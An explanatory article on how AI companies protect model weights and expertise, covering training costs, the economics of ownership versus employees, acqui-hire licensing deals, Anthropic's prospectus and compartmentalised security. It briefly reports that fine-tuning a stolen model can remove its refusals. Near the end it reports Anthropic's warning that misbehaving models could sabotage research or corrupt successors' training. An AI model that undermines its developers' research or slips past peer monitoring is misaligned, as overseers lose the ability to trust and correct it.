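# Protecting trained AI models as company property: ownership, staff departures and the theft of model weights

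## What does a company hold when it has a trained model?

Companies use legal, technical and organisational measures to try to stop others from taking or copying the AI models they have trained. Many of these measures protect the file that stores a model's weights, also called parameters. The weights are a very long list of numbers that makes up most of a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Companies therefore treat the weights like other valuable software. They claim ownership of the file, limit who can read it, and sell use of the model without handing the file over. They have much less control over the knowledge of the people who build models, since those people can resign and work for someone else.

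Profit is one reason to guard the file. In a study of how AI companies could secure their weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) gives national security as another, because future models may be capable enough to do serious harm if someone misuses them.

### How training makes the weights

A model starts as an architecture, a fixed plan of calculations arranged in layers, with blanks for numbers called weights. Engineers first fill the blanks with random numbers. Training then repeats one step a vast number of times. The computer feeds a stretch of text through the calculations and gets a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A formula compares those probabilities with the actual next token and gives a single number, the loss, which is high when the prediction was bad. The computer then uses calculus to find which small change to each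 weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size that the engineers choose.

Each training step improves the model only slightly, but there are many of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes leading models trained on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days. To predict well by the end of training, the weights have to encode a good deal of grammar, fact and programming practice. The weights are a list of numbers, and nobody can read this content from them as they would read a manual.

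The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material, such as example conversations, graded answers and solved problems. Fine-tuning works in much the same way as the earlier training, and the result is again a changed set of weights. A model that could only continue a text now answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

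Producing a model's weights takes computing power, data, and the know-how to combine them. RAND argues for guarding the weights above all else because a rival would need all three inputs to recreate them, but could use existing weights with only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The rival might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

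### What training costs

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that it cost $490 million to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate is based on 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, which adds the cost of electricity to the cost of the share of the chips' useful life that the run consumed, gave the same total. But both methods use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number.

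Newer models may well have cost more, but their developers disclose little about costs. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, at about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶). About half of the notable models in the database have no computation estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date from the same database and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND cites a figure of $78 million for GPT-4, which would make Grok 4 about six times as expensive. The mismatch between the tenfold and sixfold figures gives some idea of how rough all these numbers are.

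They also cover only the final run, which produces the model the public sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and similar work. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs also took a minority of the research computing budget, about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

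Salaries are a further expense. In a 2024 study of the cost of developing leading models, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the total to hardware, 29–49% to research and development staff and 2–6% to energy. Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These figures cover all the company's computing, including answering customers, so they are not the cost of developing a single model.

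Whoever has the weights benefits from the experiments the company paid for, because those experiments made the model work as well as it does. But the weights contain no record of the data mixtures that the researchers tried and dropped, or of the training runs that failed. A thief could run the model and fine-tune it, but would have a harder time building its successor.

Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money is spent on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could match the result for a fraction of the original cost, without obtaining the model file. This implies that companies behind the frontier will spend a larger share of their computing budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

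### What lies outside the file

People say "the model" for several things that a company stores separately, and losing one of them is very different from losing another.

The source code is ordinary software. One body of code trains the model and another runs the finished model for customers. Someone who takes the training code still needs data and chips to train a model with it. Companies still keep the training code private. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with code under an open-source licence.

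The architecture contains far less information than the weights, and RAND considers it harder to protect for that reason. An engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it, but nobody could do that with a trillion weights, which would take about 32,000 years to recite at one per second. Many employees also need to know the architecture, including researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run faster.

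The training data is large (RAND repeats a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4), but much of it is not exclusive to the company. Developers often scrape it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, who can sell it to others.

Fine-tuning a model produces another set of weights, usually as large as the first, though engineers can sometimes store the changes as a small add-on file. A company may therefore hold the original model, the version it sells and several variants for particular uses, and each needs guarding. Fine-tuning can also undo earlier fine-tuning, so someone who obtains the finished version can train it further until it answers requests its developer trained it to refuse.

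The company also holds the running service, which consists of the weights loaded into the memory of AI chips, the code that feeds them questions, the filters, the customer accounts and the billing. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts running a model with training it. During training, the weights change constantly and sit in a few tightly managed clusters of machines. Once the model goes on sale, its developer puts finished copies on many machines, often rented ones in other companies' data centres, and the weights stay unchanged in memory while the model answers millions of requests. The developer controls the software on the rented machines, and the cloud company owns the hardware.

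### How big the file is

Engineers commonly store each weight in two bytes. Reported sizes for the largest models have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years, according to Stanford HAI, so a trillion makes a reasonable example:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Engineers can halve that by rounding each weight to a single byte, usually with little loss of quality. The largest current models may be bigger, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the sizes of several of theirs. A model with ten trillion weights would take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each, which still fits on one large hard disk.

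Two terabytes is small for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. RAND counts the size of these files as an advantage to the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, though much less than training did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. These chips usually come eight to a server, so running the model would take four servers. Their 32 chips would rent for about $64 an hour at the price in Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate. The same chips would need nearly 880 years to complete the 246 million chip-hours of Grok 4's training.

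### Using a model without having it

Most customers of the leading companies never receive any weights. They send the model questions over the internet through an interface called an API, and the company's own servers compute the answers. Stanford HAI found that this was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Models whose weights anyone may download and use without restriction came second. RAND notes that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

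A company that offers its model through an API can log what customers ask, limit how much they use, and cut them off. If a customer starts using the model to write malicious software, the company may spot this in its logs and close the account the same day. But if the same person has the weights on a rented server, the company sees no requests and has no account to close. It can't take the copy back either, and may not even know the copy exists, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

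RAND observes that most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a developer can also let its own staff use the model through interfaces that make copying the weights difficult.

A competitor who stole a company's trained model would avoid the training bill and the years of experiments before it, but would still have to pay for the chips behind every answer and find customers willing to buy from a thief. Anthropic's computing bill suggests how expensive it is to run a popular AI service on top of developing the models. The stolen copy would also stay the same while the owner trained a better model. Jain and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtained it could offer it at negligible extra cost and wipe out the original provider's advantage. However,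 a thief who wanted the model only for private use, such as an intelligence service, would not need customers.

A firm can lose its advantage in three ways. Someone can take the model file from the company's systems without permission (exfiltration). Outsiders can copy the model's abilities through its answers, for example by training their own model on them (distillation). Or an employee who knows which techniques work can take that knowledge to a competitor.

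## Why can a company own a model but only employ an expert?

The weights of a trained model are much more like a machine than like an engineer's skill, even when they do work that an engineer used to do. A company can sell a machine, lock it away, lend it out or pledge it to a bank, but it cannot do any of this with an engineer's skill. The skill stays with the engineer, who may resign, and courts in most countries will not order anyone to keep working for an employer. Economists call such skill inalienable, meaning that nobody can separate it from the person who has it, so nobody can sell or seize it.

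### Ownership when contracts have gaps

The usual economic explanation for this difference is that no contract covers everything that might happen. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of an asset decides how to use it and can stop others from using it. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of the firm on this power, treating a firm as a set of non-human assets under one owner. If an employer and a worker part ways, the employer keeps those assets but loses the worker's skills.

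"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" uses a luxury yacht, its skipper, a chef and a rich customer to show how the same people can produce more with the same yacht when a different person owns it. The chef could learn to provide a special dinner service worth 240 to the customer, but learning it would take effort that the chef values at 100. Nobody can describe the service well enough to write it into a contract, so the parties bargain over the price after the chef has learned it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the service needs all three people, and any of them can block it. They split the 240 equally, so the chef would get only 80 and doesn't learn the service. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced and so can't block the service. The chef and the customer split the 240 equally, and the chef learns the service because 120 is more than the effort is worth.

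Hart and Moore conclude that people should own an asset if their effort matters a great deal to its value and they are hard to replace. They argue that people who can be shut out of an asset they depend on have less incentive to learn skills that are useful only with that asset.

Hart and Moore's *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994) applies the same idea to borrowing. An entrepreneur who borrows for a project cannot make a binding promise to keep working on it. After receiving the loan, the entrepreneur can threaten to quit unless the lender accepts a smaller repayment. The lender can seize the buildings and machines but not the entrepreneur's skill. The lender anticipates this and offers only as much as the threat of seizure can recover, so some projects that would have paid for themselves never get funded.

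### A bargaining example

Some invented numbers show what a model does to this kind of bargain. Suppose a firm's project earns 100 a year with a certain expert and 40 without, and that the expert could earn nothing elsewhere. The two of them gain 60 by working together. If they split that gain equally:

Expert's share = (100 − 40) ÷ 2 = 30

The firm gets the other 70. Now suppose the firm trains a model on the expert's work, and the firm can earn 95 using the model alone:

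Expert's share = (100 − 95) ÷ 2 = 2.5

The firm now gets 97.5. The expert is as skilled as before, and together they still earn 100. The only change is that the firm would have 95 left if the expert walked out, instead of 40. A lender worried about the expert leaving could count on that larger amount, so the firm could also borrow more.

Experts in demand can usually find work elsewhere. Suppose a rival offers the expert 40. Without the model, the expert and the firm gain only 20 by staying together (100 − 40 − 40), and the expert gets 50, which is the rival's 40 plus half the gain. With the model, the firm would have to pay at least 40 to keep someone who adds 5, so it would do better to let the expert leave.

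### What changes when knowledge can move

In the bargaining example the firm simply acquires the model. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should own which assets once AI makes workers' knowledge transferable. They use Hart and Moore's framework with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each café has a tangible asset (the shop and its ovens) and an information asset (what the manager knows about the neighbourhood). The shop is worth nothing to anyone who lacks that knowledge.

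The parties first settle who owns the assets. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as mastering a cuisine that is popular locally. At the end they divide the earnings by the Shapley value, a rule that imagines the parties joining the business one at a time, works out how much each adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order of arrival. The managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters is there too. A given manager arrives last in a third of the orders, arrives when only headquarters is present in a sixth, and arrives before headquarters in the remaining half. The manager therefore chooses effort so that:

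1/3 × (gain with everyone) + 1/6 × (gain with headquarters only) + 1/2 × (gain alone) = cost of a little more effort

Each "gain" here is the extra money that a little more effort would bring in for that group.

Suppose first that the knowledge is inalienable. If headquarters owns the shops, a manager working alone has no oven to put that knowledge to use, so the "gain alone" term drops to zero. Owning the shops doesn't strengthen headquarters' incentive either, because when it bargains with one manager, it can't run the other café without the absent manager's knowledge. The business therefore does better if the managers own their shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that decisions should rest with the person on the spot, since a central planner can't gather what that person knows.

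They argue that AI weakens the premise. A firm can now record sales, conversations and even eye movements, and train a system that picks up the rules of thumb its workers use. Once this knowledge is in a database or a set of weights, headquarters can own it together with the shop. Whether it should do so depends on two quantities. One is a multiplier, λ, for how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs the cafés jointly. The other, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. Joint ownership raises the "headquarters only" term from 1/6 to λ/6 but removes a "gain alone" term worth α/2. Multiplying through by six gives the condition under which central ownership is sure to be better:

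λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get half the value on their own (α = 0.5), joint control would have to multiply the value of their effort by more than 2.5 to meet the condition. If they could get nothing on their own, any benefit from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can still be better when the condition isn't met, for instance if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'.

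Headquarters must also be able to process this information. With N managers and the capacity to process only K of their businesses, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process information from five of them needs a multiplier of about 2.5, while one that can handle all ten needs about 1.24. AI helps here as well, because it can read far more reports than head office staff can.

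Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a central computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and soon generated their orders centrally. Single-shop retailers' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. This history fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about what language models will do, because it predates modern AI and chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper bulk buying.

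The bargaining example goes further than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which a manager's effort still matters after headquarters has the knowledge. The invented firm can earn 95 with no expert. The model also leaves out the manager's decision about whether to share what they know. A manager who expected expertise capture, the absorption of a worker's knowledge into AI resources that the employer controls, might keep quiet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do warn that centralisation can discourage people from acquiring skills. They also list forces against centralisation, including rare situations with little training data, decisions that must be made in milliseconds, and laws that require a human to decide.

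### When the expert has a model too

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the knowledge could just as well flow the other way. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a franchise's knowledge about marketing and supply chains is already at headquarters, and the local manager works from a manual. If AI can supply the skills of headquarters, a café owner may no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it, and he expects powerful AI to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 already used generative AI.

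In the invented example, suppose the firm still earns 40 alone, but the expert can now rent a model and earn 50 without the firm. Together they still make 100, so they gain 10 by cooperating. Split equally, that gives the expert 55 and the firm 45. The rented model raises the expert's share from 30 to 55, whereas the firm's own model cut it to 2.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can move outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail wherever coordination is valuable enough. The firm gains if it alone has a system trained on the expert's work, but the expert may gain as much or more if anyone can rent one as good. Goldfarb's argument fits a café owner better than someone who builds leading AI models. A researcher who quits can rent a chatbot immediately, but would still need someone to pay for a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

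### Losing a person and losing a secret

A firm whose expert resigns loses the use of the expert's skill. In the example without a model, the firm's earnings drop from 70 to 40, whether the expert joins a competitor or leaves the industry. If a thief copies the model, however, the firm's own copy still works as well as before.

The firm loses exclusivity instead, and the cost depends on who has the copy. Suppose a competitor uses it to win half the firm's customers at the old prices. The 95 that the model earned alone falls to 47.5, and it falls further if the two cut prices to compete. A thief who never sells anything might cost the firm no revenue, though an intelligence service with a powerful model could do plenty of other harm.

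An expert who leaves can also do only one full-time job at a time and might come back for a better offer, while a copied model file can be in fifty places by the evening, and the firm can't get it back that way. So a firm tries to keep its experts by making them want to stay, and it protects a model by limiting who can read the file. Trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, can cover the weights and some of what an expert knows, but it can't force the expert to work.

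### How accountants treat staff and software

Accountants make much the same distinction. Most countries outside the United States use international accounting standards, including IAS 38, which covers assets without physical form. Under IAS 38, a firm can count something as an asset only if the firm controls it, meaning it can obtain the asset's benefits and restrict other people's access to them. Under paragraph 15, a firm usually has "insufficient control" over the future benefits of a skilled team to count the team as an asset, even if it has paid for their training and expects them to stay. Software can qualify, because the firm can decide who uses it.

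The difference remains when one company buys another. The buyer has to divide the price among the things it has acquired. Suppose, with invented figures again, that it pays $500 million for a start-up with $50 million in cash and software worth $150 million. The other $300 million is recorded as goodwill, which covers whatever the buyer paid for but cannot list separately. This includes the staff, whom accountants call an assembled workforce. Under both international and American rules, the buyer cannot list them as a separate asset, even if they were the reason for the purchase. American rules do allow a buyer to record the workforce separately if it acquires a group of assets that doesn't amount to a business.

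Even so, a developer's balance sheet does not necessarily show what its models are worth. IAS 38 requires firms to treat spending on research as an expense in the year they incur it. They can count later spending on development as an asset only if they show, among other things, that they can finish the product, that it will probably bring in money, and that they can measure its cost reliably. American rules differ in the details but also treat most research and development spending as an expense.

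Training a leading model doesn't fit these conditions well. Most of the computing that Denain and Wu counted went on experiments and similar work, much of which accountants would class as research, and a firm often can't know beforehand whether a run will produce something it can sell. The firm still owns the resulting weights, whether or not its accounts list them as an asset. If another company bought the firm, the buyer would normally have to value the model and list it as technology.

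### Deals that separate the people from the software

Since 2024, several large technology companies have each hired the leaders of an AI start-up and paid for a licence to its technology without buying the start-up. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot company Inflection, along with most of its staff. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, of which about $620 million was for a licence to its models and about $30 million for an agreement not to sue over the hiring. The people who moved agreed their own pay with Microsoft.

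The software and the people were priced separately on paper, but part of the licence fee was probably payment for a peaceful departure. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, which were stronger than Inflection's, and the fee gave Inflection's investors a return on a company whose team was leaving. The investors could not sell the team, which they had never owned, but they could sell a licence to the software. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority concluded that hiring the team and licensing the technology together amounted to a merger, which it then cleared.

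Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI, another chatbot company, in August 2024. It hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of their researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, and press accounts described Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as the main attraction. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that Shazeer had left Google again by the summer of 2026. A software licence does not ordinarily end when an employee resigns, so Google would have kept its licence to the technology, which it seems to have wanted less than it wanted Shazeer.

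The case of Windsurf, which made a coding tool, shows that a company's experts and its property can end up at different companies. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the researchers. A few days later another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and business with customers. Most of the staff moved to Cognition too, though they were still free to leave, as Mohan had been.

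### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must first describe their business and its risks in a filing called Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, lists industry code 7372, which American regulators use for prepackaged software. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary on the filing, reports that Anthropic disclosed attempts by outsiders to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, sometimes by sending systematic queries through the API. The company warned that this could let competitors launch products at lower cost and make its own products less distinctive. It also described the weights as high-value targets for state espionage.

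EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic also put off training a new base model for over a month so that it could first strengthen its protection against weight theft. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the claim is specific and concerns a public document.

A company has to win over its staff, which it does not have to do with a file of weights. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost at more than $100,000 per employee per month, or at least $1.2 million a year. High pay also has drawbacks. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) notes that the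 company's stock market listing in November then made hundreds of people millionaires. People with that much money can afford to quit. Amodei also asks new hires to tell the rivals they turned down why they did so, in the hope that the rivals will tire of hearing it.

Anthropic also gives its founders and other employees some formal power. Its S-1 describes a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, held by a company that the seven co-founders control. Other employees get a class of stock that votes on certain limited matters. Neither carries a right to profits. A separate trust can choose a majority of the directors, which limits the founders' power. Still, the arrangement is close to what Hart and Moore would recommend, since it gives control over the assets to people who would be hard to replace. That control gives the founders a reason to stay,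 which matters because the company can't keep their skills if they leave.

### Who builds the next model?

The bargaining example leaves out time. The model in it earns 95 without the expert, but a real model stays as it was on the day training ended while competitors release better ones. Suppose that without experts to build a successor, the firm's earnings fall from 95 this year to 60 next year and 30 the year after, and that with them the firm would keep earning 100. The experts' share under an equal split is then:

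- this year: (100 − 95) ÷ 2 = 2.5
- next year: (100 − 60) ÷ 2 = 20
- the year after: (100 − 30) ÷ 2 = 35

These numbers are also invented, and a model may lose value faster or more slowly, but the pattern holds as long as the firm needs people to renew the model. Owning the weights weakens the bargaining position of people who do what the model can already do, such as answering routine customer questions, much more than that of people who can build the next model. By the third year of the example, the experts get more than the expert did in the original bargain without a model.

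Companies' behaviour suggests that they still depend heavily on individual experts. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google for Anthropic in 2026, and Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded start-up, lost four co-founders within a year. According to 新智元, one of the four, Lilian Weng, announced her resignation on July 27 and was reported two days later to be joining OpenAI. Her new job was to lead research on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, so OpenAI evidently thought it needed a particular person even for work intended to reduce its need for people.

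If that effort succeeds, the firm will own the means of improving the model as well as the model itself, and the experts' share will shrink again. Part of this has already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic says its models already write much of its code, a share that is still rising, and do more and more of its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

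Models that write most of the code are still far from replacing the staff, however, because someone has to choose which experiments to run, notice when a result is wrong and decide whether a new model is fit to release. As models take over more of the other work, the few people who do this well could become harder to replace and gain bargaining power, even while their colleagues lose it. The company also takes on a new risk. Anthropic warns investors that misbehaving models could undermine its research or introduce flaws into the training of their successors, and that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations. A company that relied on its models to check each other would struggle to detect these problems, so it has reason to keep people who understand how the models were made.

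## What leaves and what stays when an expert resigns?

An engineer who resigns leaves behind everything they wrote for the employer, including code, documents and emails, and takes what they remember. Much of the skill in most jobs was never written down, so it left with the worker. Workplace AI changes this because it can record how people work, then learn from the recordings.

### Skill that software can pass on

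The best evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company whose support staff answered customers' questions by text chat. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the staff could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developers had trained it on past chats to favour the habits of the most successful workers. The data cover more than 5,000 workers. Teams received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it.

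Workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant. New and less skilled workers improved the most, by roughly 30%. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers, whose chats were used to train the assistant, benefited least. They became slightly faster, but the quality of their answers fell slightly.

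Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, call customer support the clearest demonstration that skilled workers' know-how can become a resource for their whole organisation. The pattern of gains supports this, since an assistant that passes on good workers' methods should most help workers who lack those methods. But support chat suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the company had millions of recorded conversations and could tell which ones had gone well. A researcher who designs a few large training runs a year leaves far fewer examples to learn from, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right.

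### How one correction ends up in a model

Ekelhart and colleagues coined the term "expertise capture" for this absorption of workers' knowledge into an employer's AI. It can begin well before anyone trains a model. Prompts, templates, notes that an assistant keeps between sessions, and records of which suggestions a worker rejected contain some of that worker's judgment. The employer can keep using them after the worker leaves.

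In one example, a customer in financial trouble writes to a company's support desk, and the AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply. A worker replaces it with an answer that grants an approved hardship exception. The system logs both answers along with the worker's name. A quality team reviews the correction and turns it into a model answer, which the assistant can look up when a similar case arrives. Engineers then pair the bad answer with the good one and use many such pairs to train an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how the model behaves. They build the adapter into the next version of the assistant.

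| What the company holds | Tracing it to the worker | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry with both answers | Easy while the name stays attached | Possible if someone knows where all the copies are |
| Model answer that the assistant looks up | Possible if records link it to the log | Possible, though summaries based on it may survive |
| Training pair | Possible if records link it to the log | Possible, but too late for any model already trained on it |
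| Adapter trained on many pairs | Rough estimates at best | Requires deleting the whole adapter or retraining it |
| Next version of the assistant | Very hard without records of every earlier step | Deleting the original correction may change nothing |

If a company promises to delete its logs after ninety days, the deletion will not change a model already trained on them. Retraining the model without one worker's contributions is expensive. Cheaper "unlearning" methods are meant to suppress what a model learned from particular data, but they can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to check whether they worked.

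The example is hypothetical. Each step uses a standard technique, but Ekelhart and colleagues do not document a company that has taken a real correction through all of them. One correction would also barely change the next assistant. The company gains something valuable only when thousands of corrections accumulate, and by then nobody can say how much of the value each person contributed.

### What the employer and the worker can each claim

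The employer paid for the work and for the system that recorded it. It also supplied the customers, colleagues and training through which the worker developed good judgment. And it owes its clients confidentiality, so it can't let a departing worker export an AI assistant's memory full of client names and account details.

The worker can argue that the employer paid for the use of a skill during working hours, and that workers have always taken their methods with them, in memory and in personal notes. A support worker who once kept useful phrases in a notebook now keeps them in the company's assistant and loses access to them on the last day. The assistant gives the employer a partial substitute for the worker's skill, which the worker still has.

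Both claims seem right, but about different material. An employer has a strong case for keeping approved answers about its own products. The worker's case is stronger for a general prompt for calming an angry customer, and stronger still if the employer wants to simulate a recognisable former employee. The two kinds of material are hard to separate in practice because the assistant's memory often mixes them in a single sentence.

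Ekelhart and colleagues therefore want companies to prepare for departures when they build the system. The software would record who contributed each item and what engineers later made from it. It would store each general lesson separately from the case that prompted it, so that a departing worker could take the lesson without the client's details. When a worker left, the company would list everything they had contributed and export, delete or keep each item as the contract required. Existing products do only parts of this, and it is still unclear whether software can reliably separate a lesson from its case. European data protection law gives limited help because its right to data portability covers personal data that someone has provided, but not what a system has inferred from it.

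### Workers who hold back

Workers may share less if they expect companies to capture their expertise. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment that Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li ran with 971 people recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website. A random half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that left this out. The economists then offered everyone $10 for permission to share their past survey data. In the group told about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. That group was also less willing to take part in future surveys at the usual pay.

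Random assignment makes it likely that the explanation caused the difference. But the participants had only $10 and some survey answers at stake, while an employee who refuses to use the company's assistant may fall behind colleagues or annoy a manager. Most of the informed group still agreed to share. The experiment shows that people put a price on this kind of data once they understand its use, but an employer can't use it to predict how much its own staff will hold back.

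Cullen and her co-authors also built a theory of the bargaining, in which this holding back lowers productivity and makes the firm's AI worse. The workers they surveyed wanted each person to own and sell their own data, but an invented example shows how that could leave them with little. Suppose ten workers know the same technique, and a recording of it is worth $1,000 to their employer, which needs only one. If they sell separately, the employer can buy from any of them, so competition pushes the price towards zero. If they bargain as a group, the employer needs their agreement, and an equal split with the employer gives them $500, or $50 each. The economists therefore favour collective bargaining about work data. This helps a handful of top researchers less, because each knows something different and faces little competition from the others.

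### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Someone who builds AI models can also leave with algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These might include a new way to clean training data, an arrangement of a model's layers that needs less computing, or a trick that speeds up answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on protecting weights to this kind of knowledge. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

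A company can keep a file of weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in the code, a slide, several chat messages and the memories of thirty people at the same time. It may also be brief enough to leak through an overheard phone call, as the central idea of the transformer was. An insight's value doesn't seem to determine how easy it is to protect, so a company can't rely on guarding a few obvious secrets.

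An insight about training can improve many models, whereas a stolen weights file gives the thief only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that made chatbots far more useful. Someone who had learned of it before publication would have had no model to run, but with chips, data and engineers they could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A departure is therefore especially damaging when the expert joins a well-funded competitor, which has the means to use the idea.

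The RAND team lists 44 ways to obtain insights without permission, in nine categories that range from hacking unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Most also threaten model weights, but six are specific to insights, including the risk from former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts in AI and security rated how feasible each method was. They judged former employees a risk even when the attacker was an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. These ratings are informed opinion, since nobody has counted the insights lost through conversation.

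Insiders can also eavesdrop on a company. In October 2026, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported that prosecutors accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The accusation is unproven. Controls on the model file would not prevent this kind of recording.

### Dividing up what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence. This means splitting sensitive work into separate areas and letting people see only the ones they need, which limits what an expert who resigns can take with them. The team sets out five levels of protection, each building on the one before and designed to stop a stronger attacker.

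| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the company divides knowledge | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | No formal division | Very little |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, encrypted messages and a set exit procedure |
| 3 | A criminal group with $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for research, and software that watches for unusual behaviour |
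| 4 | A state agency with 100 people and $10 million | Encryption separates the compartments | Travel rules, reporting of relationships and remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on sensitive insights, travel restrictions and living quarters on site |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly require good security habits, many of which the RAND team thinks leading developers may already have. Level 3 starts to slow people down. The higher levels would change what it is like to work at the company, and some of their measures might need government help. Those restrictions would burden staff more than protecting the weights does, because they apply to conversations and documents as well as to the file that holds the weights.

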